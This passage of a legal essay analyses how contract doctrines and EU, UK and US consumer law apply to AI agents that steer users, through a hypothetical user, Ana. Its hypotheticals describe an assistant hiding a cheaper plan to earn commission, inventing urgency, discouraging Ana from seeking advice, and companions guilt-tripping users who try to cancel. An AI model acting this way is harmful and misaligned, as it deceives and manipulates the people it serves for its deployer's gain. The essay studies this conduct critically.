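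Lord Burrows preferred a different test, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary. He would have allowed the claim if the airline had deliberately made the agency more vulnerable and had not genuinely believed that it could refuse the commission. The trial judge had found that its belief was genuine.

In Australia, the New South Wales Court of Appeal has confined duress to unlawful conduct. *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure* (2026) argues that if Australian law does recognize lawful-act duress, its courts should adopt Lord Hodge's standard.

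American law is slightly more favorable to claimants. Under section 176 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints, some threats are improper whatever the terms of the deal, such as a threat of a crime or of criminal prosecution. Others are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair, including a threat to do something that would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the person making the threat.

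### What an AI agent could threaten

The clearest case is a company that forces users to pay to keep or regain access to their own material. *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (Faraoni, 2024) gives the example of a website that blocks users from their content until they pay for an app. A personal agent could do this with more at stake. For example, after a user has spent a year telling an assistant about her health, work and family, it could tell her that the company will delete everything unless she moves to a paid plan.

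If the company's terms promise to keep the data, or if data-protection law entitles her to a copy the company refuses to give, the company is threatening to act unlawfully and she has a good argument. If the terms let it close free accounts at will, she would probably lose in England, because charging for something that used to be free is ordinary commerce. She might do better in the United States if the price is unfair, since deletion would hurt her and save the company very little. But she would struggle anywhere if she could download her history and take it to a competitor, because she would then have a reasonable alternative.

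Elhauge, an American legal scholar, would treat a threat of a lawful act as coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the person making it would not have carried out the act if no threat had been possible. A company that routinely deletes idle free accounts to save storage is warning its users when it tells them their accounts will be deleted. The threat is contrived if the company would otherwise have kept the accounts and threatens to delete them only because users will pay to prevent it. This seems a sensible way to separate a price increase from extortion, though users would need the company's internal records to tell which they faced.

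Most softer techniques do not involve a threat. Flattery makes an offer more attractive, but the user is no worse off for refusing it. A nudge, such as listing one plan first, often works because the user does not notice it, whereas a victim of duress feels the pressure and gives in. False urgency comes closer to a threat, but a seller who says a price ends tonight is only threatening not to sell at that price tomorrow, and courts very rarely treat a refusal to contract as illegitimate. If the deadline is invented, misrepresentation is the better complaint.

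A companion app might also threaten to stop talking to a user who won't upgrade. Faraoni notes that English judges have treated a threat to abandon someone as undue influence, so a dependent user would probably do better claiming undue influence.

### Unconscionable dealing in Australia and England

The leading Australian case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). An elderly couple who had emigrated from Italy and spoke limited English mortgaged property to guarantee the debts of their son's building company. They thought their liability was limited to $50,000 and six months, but it was unlimited. The bank knew the company was in serious trouble, but its manager did not tell the couple, who were unaware of it. The High Court set the transaction aside.

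Justice Mason explained in *Amadio* that a victim of undue influence does not exercise an independent will, whereas a victim of unconscionable dealing may decide independently but from a position of special disadvantage that the other party exploits. The disadvantage must seriously affect the person's ability to judge their own interests, so weaker bargaining power alone is not enough.

In *Thorne v Kennedy*, the stronger party had helped create the weaker party's disadvantage. Ms Thorne had moved to Australia to marry Mr Kennedy, a property developer worth at least $18 million. Ten days before the wedding, when her family had already flown in, she learned the terms of his prenuptial agreement. She would get nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without children. He had told her there would be no wedding unless she signed. An independent solicitor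 urged her not to, but she signed the agreement, and then a nearly identical one after the wedding.

The High Court found both undue influence and unconscionable conduct, so it did not need to decide whether there was also duress. Kennedy knew about her weak position and had made it worse by rushing her and not offering to help her return home. Good advice did not make the agreements enforceable, because she felt powerless to follow it.

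English courts are stricter about the terms, which must be "overreaching and oppressive", not merely hard. They also require that one party exploited the other's serious disadvantage, such as poverty, ignorance or lack of advice, in a morally culpable way. Lord Burrows observed in *Times Travel* that in almost all past English cases the victim was an individual with a mental weakness such as inexperience, confusion in old age or emotional strain.

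### The American and Canadian versions

American courts usually call the doctrine unconscionability. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), Ora Lee Williams bought household goods in installments over several years. Under a clause in the store's contracts, no item was fully hers until she had paid off all of them. When she fell behind after buying a $515 stereo, the store tried to repossess everything. The store knew she was supporting seven children on $218 a month in government benefits. The appeals court said unconscionability generally means an absence of meaningful choice together with terms that unreasonably favor the other party. It sent the case back to the trial court to apply that test.

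American judges use the doctrine of unconscionability against harsh clauses more readily than against high prices. A New York judge did intervene over price in *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), where a salesman had sold a $300 freezer to a couple on welfare for $900.

Canada has gone furthest in the weaker party's favor. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), a food-delivery driver challenged a standard contract that required arbitration in the Netherlands, with an upfront fee of US$14,500 (Lerners, *Heller v. Uber in the SCC, Part 3*). Seven of the nine judges held the clause unconscionable because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was improvident. A bargain is improvident if it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker one, and it need not be "grossly" unfair (Girgis, 2020). Courts judge improvidence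 as of the day the parties made the contract. The inequality can include what the law-firm note *Unconscionable* (2020) calls "cognitive asymmetry", where only one party can appreciate the full impact of the terms.

Canadian courts disagreed before *Heller* about whether the stronger party must know of the other's weakness, as Law360 Canada's *SCC Uber decision provides clear guidance on unconscionability* recounts. The majority in *Heller* decided that this knowledge is not required. Justice Côté dissented and would have held the parties to their agreement.

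| Country | Weakness | Knowledge | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Serious disadvantage, such as poverty, ignorance or lack of advice | Morally culpable exploitation | Overreaching and oppressive |
| Australia | Special disadvantage that seriously affects judgment of one's own interests | Generally, the stronger party knew or ought to have known | Unfairness is evidence of exploitation, with no fixed threshold |
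| United States | Absence of meaningful choice | Relevant but not a formal requirement | Unreasonably favorable to the stronger party |
| Canada | Inability to protect one's interests in the bargaining | Not required | Undue advantage or disadvantage |

### Whether an agent's inferences give its deployer knowledge

An agent that has talked to a customer for months may have recorded that she is lonely, in debt or confused, which a shop assistant may never notice. One could therefore argue that the deployer always has the knowledge of a customer's vulnerability that Australian and English claimants often struggle to prove.

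The argument is strongest when the user has explicitly disclosed the weakness. If she tells the assistant that she keeps forgetting which bills she has paid, and it saves that to its memory, the deployer holds much the same kind of information as the bank did in *Amadio*. Justice Mason required only awareness of facts that would suggest the weakness to a reasonable person. An inference that affects only the model's tone and appears in no stored record is much weaker evidence. In either case, the claimant must also persuade a court that the company knows what its software has recorded, which is a separate dispute.

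A later Australian ruling, *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2013), makes the argument harder. A gambler who had lost $20.5 million sued a casino whose staff knew about his past gambling problems. The High Court thought him capable of looking after his own interests. It added that a claimant must prove a "predatory state of mind", and that indifference to a customer's interests is not enough. Four years later, the court repeated in *Thorne* the milder test that the stronger party "knew or ought to have known" of the weaker party's disadvantage. Under *Kakavas*, a deployer has a good defense if its agent sells to confused users the same way it sells to everyone else, but not if it trains the agent to push harder when a user seems confused.

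Deliberate ignorance is a poor defense. In *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd* (2022), the same court ruled against lenders whose agent had avoided learning about the finances of a borrower with no income. But an AI company has a better reason not to look, because users expect their conversations to stay private. In the University of Auckland's *New Zealand law lags where dark patterns target the vulnerable* (2026), the researcher Yuvaraj suggests that courts could intervene where a business should have been more alert to someone's vulnerability. Applying that rule to AI agents would encourage companies to scan private conversations for signs of vulnerability.

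Knowledge alone is not enough to establish the claim. The old cases involve poverty and confusion, but a lonely person can usually compare energy plans as well as anyone else. Loneliness would matter if it left the user so dependent on the assistant that she could no longer judge its advice, and she could rely on *Thorne* if the company had encouraged that dependence. She would also have to show that the company took advantage of her dependence.

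Finding weakness too easily could harm vulnerable customers. Kiener and Patterson cite the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's argument that people in desperate circumstances still need the power to make binding contracts. If suppliers could not rely on contracts with customers whom software had marked as lonely or indebted, they might make those customers fewer offers.

### Computational manipulation

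Faraoni's work on English contract law concerns influence that people do not notice, which he calls computational manipulation. In his account, software analyzes a person's data, finds what influences them, and rearranges what they see so that they choose what the company wants.

His main example is a man who cannot sleep and has always refused to take pills. A company's software detects that he buys readily when his baby's safety is at stake. It shows him real news stories about babies hurt in accidents linked to their parents' lack of sleep. After several bad nights, just before a long drive with the baby, he sees an advertisement saying that a strong man sleeps so that he can protect his family. The website is in his father's favorite color and has already filled in his details. He buys the pills at a fair price, and nobody has lied to him.

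Faraoni concludes that the existing doctrines mostly do not cover this case. Duress fails because the man never feels threatened. Undue influence fails because he does not know of any relationship with the software, and the purchase is too ordinary to call for explanation. Faraoni is willing to accept that the man was at a serious disadvantage and that the company was morally culpable, but unconscionable dealing fails because a fair price for sleeping pills would not shock an English court.

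He therefore proposes that courts consider a buyer's motive, which English contract law normally ignores, and treat contracts that result from computational manipulation as invalid. In his article *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, he also points out that the EU's ban on manipulative AI does not apply in the UK and asks whether contracts made this way are valid there.

The diagnosis is persuasive for hidden targeting, but less so for conversational agents. Ana knows she is talking to an assistant and may come to trust it, so the objection that she perceives no relationship does not apply to her. The remedy would also require courts to have a reliable way to distinguish software that found a person's weak point from a commercial that happened to reach him on a bad day, since advertisers have always appealed to people's motives.

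### Applying both doctrines to Ana

Ana has no claim for duress in any variant. In Variant A the assistant hides the $300 plan but makes no threat. In Variant B it pressures her but does not threaten her with any consequence for waiting, and she could keep her current plan while she calls her brother. In Variant C she feels no pressure because she does not know about the purchase. Duress would help her only if the assistant had made a real threat, such as to delete her history unless she signed up. She could then rely on the threat without proving that she had trusted the assistant.

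Unconscionable dealing gives her a better argument than duress. Her claim in Variant B is strongest in Australia, where she could argue that months of friendly conversation made her dependent and that the deployer's own product cut her off from advice. On that argument, the deployer helped create her disadvantage, much as Kennedy helped create Thorne's. The dependence would have to be severe, and a $120 loss is weak evidence of exploitation. In England her claim would almost certainly fail, because a plan that costs 40 percent too much is not oppressive.

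Canadian law looks most promising for Variant A. Only the assistant could see the whole market, which resembles cognitive asymmetry, and a court might find that paying an extra $120 for nothing was improvident, even if not grossly so. The supplier's ignorance of how the assistant persuaded her would also matter less, since Canadian law does not require knowledge. But *Heller* concerned a company's own standard terms, and a court would have to extend it to an inequality that someone else's software had created.

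The doctrine fits Variant C poorly in every country. Ana could not protect her interests while the assistant was buying, but only because she had delegated the task. If she was confused when she gave the standing instruction, and the assistant had recorded signs of her confusion, she could challenge the delegation itself. Otherwise her complaint is about how the assistant used its authority, not that anyone exploited a weakness to obtain it.

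## The case that existing consumer law is enough: the EU and the UK

Private law gives Ana little practical help, so her protection depends largely on what a consumer-protection authority could do about the deployer. EU and UK statutes already forbid businesses from misleading or pressuring consumers, whatever tools they use. One view is that authorities can simply apply these statutes to AI agents.

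The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer regulator, takes this view. It told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that "the same rules apply whether using AI or human agents". A business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent.

Technology companies largely agree that existing consumer law is enough. CCIA (2025), a trade association for the industry, told UK regulators that the legal questions about AI agents are "not new". For example, the question of who pays when an agent makes a mistake resembles questions that have come up with driverless cars and defamatory chatbots. Companies also told the European Commission that existing EU law covers the harms.

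Regulators benefit from saying that their powers cover a new product, and companies want to avoid new duties. Their agreement that existing law is enough is therefore weak evidence, and the argument depends on what the statutes require.

### The EU test for an aggressive practice

The annex to the EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority need not examine their effect. Articles 6 to 9 prohibit misleading and aggressive practices, which authorities and courts assess case by case. For everything else, a general clause in Article 5 prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behavior. Max-EuP's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive* explains that the rules on misleading practices protect the basis of a consumer's choice, while the rules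 on aggressive practices protect the freedom to choose.

Under Article 8, an authority must first find harassment, coercion or undue influence. It must then find that this significantly impairs, or is likely to significantly impair, the average consumer's freedom of choice. Finally, it must find that the practice leads, or is likely to lead, the consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

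Article 2(j) defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The trader need not use or threaten force. Article 9 lists what authorities must take into account:

- the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice;
- threatening or abusive language or behavior;
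- the exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance that the trader knows about and that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment;
- onerous or disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract or switching to another trader;
- threats to do something illegal.

Several of these could apply to an AI agent. If an assistant learned that a user had just lost her job and brought up a loan every evening that week, both its persistence and its use of her misfortune would count against the deployer.

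This test differs from the private-law doctrine of the same name in several ways.

| | English private law | UCPD |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Trust or ascendancy, unless the pressure was open | A position of power; no personal relationship needed |
| Whose reaction counts | The claimant's own | The average consumer's, or that of the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group |
| Effect | The influence led to this transaction | A likely effect is enough |
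| Pressure | Not needed if someone abused trust | Always needed |
| Result | The claimant can undo the contract | An authority or court can stop the practice and penalize the trader |

In most respects the UCPD is easier to use. An authority does not have to show that any particular user trusted the assistant. It can also obtain an order to stop the practice without proving loss, intention or negligence, so it does not have to establish what the deployer's engineers meant the agent to do.

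The UCPD is narrower than private law in one respect, because it requires pressure. In *Allcard v Skinner*, the court presumed undue influence although nobody had pressed the claimant for her gifts. Under Article 2(j), an abuse of trust without pressure is not undue influence. An assistant that uses a friendly relationship to win agreement without pressuring the user may therefore be easier to challenge in private law than under the UCPD.

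### What the Court of Justice has decided

National authorities and courts apply the UCPD, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets it when a national court asks. The CJEU has ruled on aggressive practices only a few times. Three of those rulings are relevant here, though none concerned AI.

In *Wind Tre* (2018), two Italian telephone companies sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail already switched on, without telling buyers about these services, which could cost money. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 130/18* (2018), this was an aggressive practice because it was "inertia selling", which means demanding payment for something the consumer never asked for.

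The buyers did not know about the services and so felt no pressure, but that did not matter because inertia selling is in the annex. The ruling helps anyone challenging purchases made without a consumer's knowledge, but it offers little guidance on undue influence.

The Court came closer to that question in *Orange Polska* (2019). A Polish telephone company let customers order a contract online or by phone, then sent a courier with the papers, which they had to sign during the visit. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, provided that customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It would become aggressive if the courier added pressure, for example by warning that a customer who delayed would get worse terms later, or by saying that the courier would get a bad evaluation from the employer if the customer didn't sign. The Court explained that undue influence means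 actively forcing the consumer's will through a certain pressure, and that it can exist even if the conduct is otherwise lawful.

The courier's plea about the evaluation makes the customer feel responsible for someone else's trouble, without threatening the customer. An AI companion that tells a user how hurt it will be if she cancels uses much the same technique, so *Orange Polska* gives some support for treating emotional pressure by software as undue influence.

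The third ruling, *Compass Banca* (2024), limits how far authorities can take this. An Italian bank offered loan customers insurance against risks unrelated to the loan and had them sign both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional, but according to Italy's competition authority, customers widely saw the two products as a single offer (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). The authority considered the practice aggressive, noted that people who need a loan often need money quickly, and fined the bank €4.7 million. It had wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signatures.

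The Court held that offering the two products together was not aggressive in itself, because it did not amount to harassment, coercion or undue influence. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) notes that it could still be a misleading action, depending on the circumstances. The Court called the bank's practice "framing". *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a blog post on the ruling, notes that this term usually refers to a cognitive bias, not a sales method. The word matters for AI agents because every recommendation frames a choice in some way. After *Compass Banca*, an authority alleging an aggressive practice must show more than a presentation that favors one option.

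### The average consumer and cognitive bias

The Italian court had also asked whether the average consumer is still the right standard now that psychologists have shown how often people choose irrationally. Hinrichs and De Hert trace the standard back to *Cassis de Dijon*, a 1979 ruling in which the Court preferred informing consumers over banning products and practices. Judges decide for themselves how the average consumer would typically react, without needing surveys or statistics.

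In *Compass Banca* the Court kept the average-consumer standard but read it more realistically. The average consumer is only *reasonably* well-informed, so a trader can break the law by omitting important information, and only *reasonably* observant, so a cognitive bias may affect their decisions. But the possibility of bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. An authority must have "duly established" that the practice, in the particular circumstances, affected the average consumer enough to materially distort their behavior.

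Hinrichs and De Hert call this a cautious broadening with what seems to be a high threshold, and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. Under that threshold, an authority would need to show how a particular AI agent's wording affected its users' choices. General research on how people defer to machines would not be enough. Deployers that test different wordings on their users may hold the necessary evidence.

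### How the rules on misleading practices catch a hidden commission

Most complaints about steering do not depend on the rules on aggression. Article 6 prohibits false statements and true statements whose overall presentation is likely to deceive. The deception can concern a product's benefits, its price, a supposed price advantage or "the motives for the commercial practice". An assistant that presents itself as looking for the user's best deal while ranking plans by commission deceives the user about those motives, even if every price it quotes is correct.

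Under Article 7, a trader may not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or hide its commercial intent when this is not obvious from the context. An energy company's own assistant would pass this test more easily than a general-purpose assistant, whose users have little reason to suspect that one supplier pays for sign-ups and another does not.

In both cases, the deception must also be likely to change a transactional decision. An undisclosed commission that is the same for every supplier might not meet this condition, because the user would probably have bought the same plan had they known about it. A commission does meet the condition if it causes a cheaper plan to be left off the list.

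Legislators tightened these rules for online rankings in 2019. Online marketplaces must now tell consumers the main criteria for ranking offers in search results, according to EU Monitor. The same amendment added to the annex the practice of showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher position. According to its preamble, the payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale.

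It is less clear whether a conversation with an assistant counts as a search. The UCPD defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses, and an assistant that names one plan as the best gives that plan more prominence than the others. A deployer could reply that a user who asks for advice has not made a search query, and that one recommendation is not a list of results. The reply seems weak when the user asked the assistant to find a plan. Even if it succeeded, the deployer would still have to comply with Articles 6 and 7.

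### UK law since 2024

The UK kept almost the same tests after leaving the EU. They are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which defines undue influence in nearly the same words as the UCPD. The Act takes a broader view of vulnerability, adding the consumer's circumstances, which could include bereavement or isolation, to the infirmity, age and credulity mentioned in the UCPD.

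The larger change is in enforcement. The CMA used to have to take a business to court, but it can now decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reads the CMA's documents as applying these powers to AI agents just as to human conduct. EU countries must set a maximum fine of at least 4 percent of a business's turnover in the countries concerned, but only for widespread infringements that several national authorities tackle together.

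A fine based on turnover is a serious deterrent even when each customer loses little. Ana's deployer earned $6 million in commissions from 100,000 sign-ups. If its worldwide turnover is $1 billion, the CMA could fine it up to $100 million.

Emma Cochrane, the CMA's head of consumer protection, reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that the agency had opened 20 investigations under these powers by October 2026. Since April it had settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. Most of the cases concern prices, reviews and other familiar subjects.

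The only AI investigation Cochrane mentions is into how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to its Microsoft 365 plans, including the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot. That case concerns how a company sold an AI product, not what an AI agent said to a customer. That the Act covers steering by AI agents is therefore still the regulator's own reading, though a natural one.

### The CMA's two documents on AI agents

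The CMA published its guidance together with a research report, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which describes the risks in more detail. One risk is that an agent is not a "faithful servant". Agents that optimize for engagement or sales might steer people toward products that earn the provider more but suit the buyer less, and personalization could make the steering harder to notice. The CMA concluded that an agent which "steers, pressures or misleads consumers" against their economic interests is likely to break the law.

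That sentence goes slightly further than the statute. The Act prohibits misleading and aggressive practices and failures of professional diligence, but it does not make "steering" a separate offense. A supermarket steers shoppers when it puts its own brand at eye level. For steering to be unlawful, the CMA would have to show that it falls under one of the Act's headings, which is easiest when the incentives are hidden.

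Both documents include examples close to Ana's situation. In the guidance, a deal-comparison company uses an AI agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest match. The CMA expects the company to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. The report's example is an agent that looks for better deals on utilities and can switch customers between providers. The CMA lists hidden incentives and biased recommendations among the legal risks. As safeguards, it suggests that the agent disclose incentives and affiliations and ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, and that the business keep audit logs.

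The CMA was less certain in the same report's summary, where it wrote that AI agents raise new questions about whether current consumer-protection tools are "fit for purpose". Later in the report, it called the existing regime a strong foundation and argued against sweeping regulation. These statements are compatible if the prohibitions are adequate and the doubt is about detection and enforcement, but the CMA did not say which tools it meant.

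The regulator had an early opportunity to use its position when Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. CMA (2026) reports that Meta had told it about the launch several weeks earlier and changed its terms and conditions after discussions, making them fairer to consumers. The CMA added that suppliers of such agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works, and must put customers' interests "at the heart of design". The CMA will review how Muse behaves in practice.

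The episode supports the view that regulators can get results from existing law. But the change the CMA announced concerned the contract terms, which anyone can read. The CMA announced no finding about how Muse chooses what to recommend, which is much harder to check.

The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the CMA and the UK regulators for financial services, data protection and communications, covers how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. An agent that switches energy plans, reads emails and makes payments falls under several sets of these rules at once.

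### Is knowledge of a person's weaknesses a position of power?

The UCPD does not define "position of power". In the obvious examples, the trader controls something the consumer needs. A garage that has a customer's car can press her to pay an inflated bill, and a lender can press a borrower who is behind on repayments. An AI agent usually lacks that kind of control but has information about the user, such as when she tends to give in, whom she trusts and what she worries about.

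Article 9 gives one reason to doubt that information about a consumer is enough to give a trader power over them. It already deals with a trader's knowledge of a consumer's weakness, but mentions only a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgment. This limit would have little purpose if ordinary personal knowledge conferred power. Sellers have also always known more than buyers, and a salesman who remembers that a customer dislikes haggling has not gained power over that customer in any ordinary sense.

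The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD takes the broader view that a trader who uses information about particular consumers' vulnerabilities may be exerting undue influence. The guidance does not bind courts, and it leaves open how using this information puts pressure on consumers.

The better argument relies on the agent's control as well as its knowledge of the user. A general assistant may decide which offers a user sees, in what order and with what explanation, and it can raise the subject again at any time. A user who has entrusted it with her accounts and routines would also find it inconvenient to leave. This combination looks more like power than personal data alone does. A court that accepted the argument could still treat a shop with a good customer database differently, because only the agent stands between the consumer and other sellers.

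### Is gentle persuasion pressure?

Even a powerful trader exerts undue influence only if it applies pressure. *Orange Polska* requires conduct that forces the consumer's will, and *Compass Banca* shows that a slanted presentation does not do so by itself. The preamble to the UCPD also accepts marketing that influences behavior, such as product placement and incentives, as long as consumers can still make an informed decision. An assistant that is patient, warm and always agreeable does not seem to pressure the user.

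If the gentle assistant also lies or conceals something, the rules on misleading practices apply. The difficult case is persuasion that is gentle and truthful but tailored to one person's weak point, as in Faraoni's example of the sleepless father who buys pills after seeing real news stories about accidents. Article 6 might cover it on the theory that the seller hid its motives, but the father knew he was looking at an advertisement.

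An authority could instead rely on the general clause in Article 5, which does not mention pressure. The clause requires professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect, in line with honest market practice or good faith. If a company markets a personal adviser, good faith could plausibly rule out using what a user confides to sell to her. This is probably the most promising route for such cases, but also the vaguest. An authority would still have to show a material distortion, and a deployer could fairly complain that nobody had told it in advance which practices were prohibited.

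### Is the average consumer the right measure?

Asking how a typical viewer would react makes sense for a television commercial, which is the same for everyone, but an AI agent can say something different to each user. A message that sways one anxious person might not sway the average consumer, and a trader could argue that this makes it lawful. Hinrichs and De Hert report that some scholars consider the UCPD poorly equipped for digital markets, where a design can detect or even create vulnerabilities. These scholars would treat vulnerability as something everyone has at times, rather than a trait of special groups.

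The UCPD adjusts its average-consumer test for some groups. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the test is the average member of that group. The same test applies if a practice is likely to distort only the behavior of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could foresee this. Loneliness is not on the EU list, but a lonely person might count as part of a targeted group if the agent adjusts its approach to signs of loneliness.

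The Commission's 2021 guidance goes further and suggests that authorities can assess highly personalized practices from the perspective of the single person who received the message. That would solve the problem, but it would also remove the protection that the average-consumer test gives traders against liability toward unusually gullible people. A company would have to anticipate how each user will react. This seems fair when its own software predicted the reaction and acted on that prediction, but much less fair when the agent sent everyone the same message. The CJEU has not endorsed the single-person standard, and in *Compass Banca* it did not take up the Italian court's suggestion that modern markets require stronger protection.

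### Hyper-engaging design as a test case

Some consumer lawyers argue that "hyper-engaging" dark patterns are undue influence under the UCPD. These patterns are features such as endless feeds, autoplay and daily streaks that keep people using a service longer than they want to. If the lawyers are right, undue influence also covers an AI companion that prolongs conversations or makes users reluctant to cancel.

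The first step in the argument is to identify a transactional decision. The Court has interpreted the term broadly enough to cover a decision to enter a shop. The Commission's guidance also includes continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, so the term can cover users of a free app who pay nothing when they scroll for another hour. This step is easy for a paid AI subscription, because the user decides each month whether to keep paying.

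On this view, the company's power comes from designing the whole environment and knowing what holds each user's attention. The pressure comes from repetition, which fits the word "persistence" in Article 9. Finally, a habit the company has deliberately strengthened limits the user's ability to make an informed decision about when to stop.

The last two steps are the weak ones. An endless feed removes a natural stopping point, but it does not pressure the user as the Polish courier might have. The user may also be well informed but lack self-control, in which case the design has impaired her willpower rather than her knowledge. A court that ignored this difference would struggle to explain why a gripping television series is lawful.

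The argument is much stronger for features that respond when a user tries to leave. Suppose a companion responds to a goodbye by saying that it feels abandoned, or to a cancellation request by reminding the user of everything she has confided. It is using their relationship to change a particular decision as she makes it, which is recognizable as pressure under *Orange Polska*. If she has to get through five such messages before she can cancel, Article 9's reference to obstacles to ending a contract also applies. On this reading, the UCPD covers an AI agent that resists a user's choice but not one that is merely pleasant to talk to, even if the latter takes up more of her time.

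### Ana under EU and UK law

An authority would have a strong case in Variant A. The assistant made a false recommendation and concealed both the cheaper plan and the commission. An average consumer who saw two equivalent plans would choose the cheaper one, so the deception was likely to change the decision. The authority can proceed against the deployer even though Ana's contract is with the supplier, because the UCPD covers any trader's practice that is directly connected with promoting or selling a product. It would not need to argue that the practice was aggressive, and that argument would probably fail after *Compass Banca*.

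In Variant B the authority could argue undue influence, because the months of conversation gave the deployer a position of power and the assistant applied pressure when it discouraged Ana from calling her brother. The deployer would answer that a reasonably circumspect adult would call him anyway. But Article 8 requires authorities to consider the whole factual context, so the relevant person is an average consumer who has confided in the assistant for months. Many such people would probably give in to the pressure.

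The authority would have an easier case against the assistant's claim that there was no time. The UCPD's annex prohibits falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision, and the UK Act contains a similar ban. If the assistant meant that the plan was about to be withdrawn, and that was false, the authority would not need to prove power, pressure or any effect on the average consumer. If the assistant was only vaguely hurrying Ana, the authority would have to rely on the argument about undue influence.

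Variant C is harder because the tests depend on a decision by a consumer, and Ana was asleep when the assistant switched her plan. She made a decision earlier, when she gave the standing instruction. If the deployer did not tell her then that it earned commission on some plans, it left out something she needed to know before delegating. She makes another decision if she receives notice of the switch and keeps the plan, since keeping a product also counts as a decision. An authority could therefore challenge what the deployer told her before and after the purchase.

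To challenge the purchase itself, the authority might compare Ana with the Italian customers in *Wind Tre*, who had to pay for services they had never requested. The comparison is imperfect because those customers had asked only for a SIM card, while Ana had asked the assistant to act on her energy costs. The authority would have to persuade a court that asking for lower bills is not a request for a plan that costs $120 more.

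## The case that existing consumer law is enough: the United States and Australia

American federal law has no general ban on undue influence over consumers. To stop a company from pressuring or steering them, an agency must show that the conduct is deceptive, unfair or abusive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair conduct across most of the economy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can act against all three kinds, but only by firms that deal in consumer financial products and services.

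| Test | What the agency must prove | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers; they interpret it reasonably in the circumstances; and it is material, meaning likely to affect their choice | Most businesses |
| Unfairness (15 U.S.C. 45(n)) | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury; consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury; and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it | Most businesses |
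| Abusiveness (12 U.S.C. 5531(d)) | The practice materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition, or takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the firm to act in their interests | Consumer financial products and services |

None of these tests requires proof that the company meant to harm anyone. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) examines how the tests apply to software. "UDAP" is short for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices". Most of the paper concerns discrimination in lending, but it also covers chatbots that give advice.

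### Deception and disclaimers

Variant A is a fairly ordinary deception case. The assistant told Ana that the $420 plan was the best one for her, she had no reason to treat this as advertising, and price matters to almost anyone choosing an energy plan. The FTC brought much the same case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, alleging that it sold positions in rankings it called objective. LendEDU agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000.

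The deployer would probably point to a disclaimer, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Gillis and colleagues think it is unclear whether such notices protect a company, because people may still reasonably rely on an answer that seems plausible or comes from a service they expect to be authoritative. The FTC's position is that "pro forma" disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. In *FTC v. FleetCor*, a 2022 case about advertised fuel savings, a federal court held that tiny print did not correct the ads' overall impression.

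*FleetCor* did not involve a chatbot, so applying it to AI agents is an argument by analogy. Ana's simpler answer to the deployer is that warning her about the assistant's mistakes does not indicate that a supplier is paying for the recommendation. Disclosing the $60 beside the recommendation would give the deployer a much better defense, although Ana still would not know that the $300 plan existed.

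### A $120 loss across a million users

The FTC could also call the steering unfair, a word that once gave the agency wide discretion. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children, and *The Washington Post* scoffed that the plan would make it a "great national nanny". Congress then curbed the agency's powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. The FTC adopted the three-part test in a policy statement in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1994. To call a sales technique unfair, the FTC therefore has to show that it harms people, not just that the agency's chair finds it distasteful.

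A small loss can be a substantial injury if enough people suffer it. If the assistant steers a million users to the $420 plan, they overpay by a total of $120 million a year, and the deployer collects $60 million in commissions. Orkin, a pest-control company, raised annual fees for about 207,000 customers whose contracts fixed those fees, and collected more than $7 million it was not owed, about $34 per customer. In 1988, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the increase was unfair.

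The agency would still have to choose a baseline for measuring injury. If a user had been paying $450, the switch saved her $30, and the deployer would say it had injured nobody. The better comparison is with the advice the assistant claimed to be giving, which would have saved her $150.

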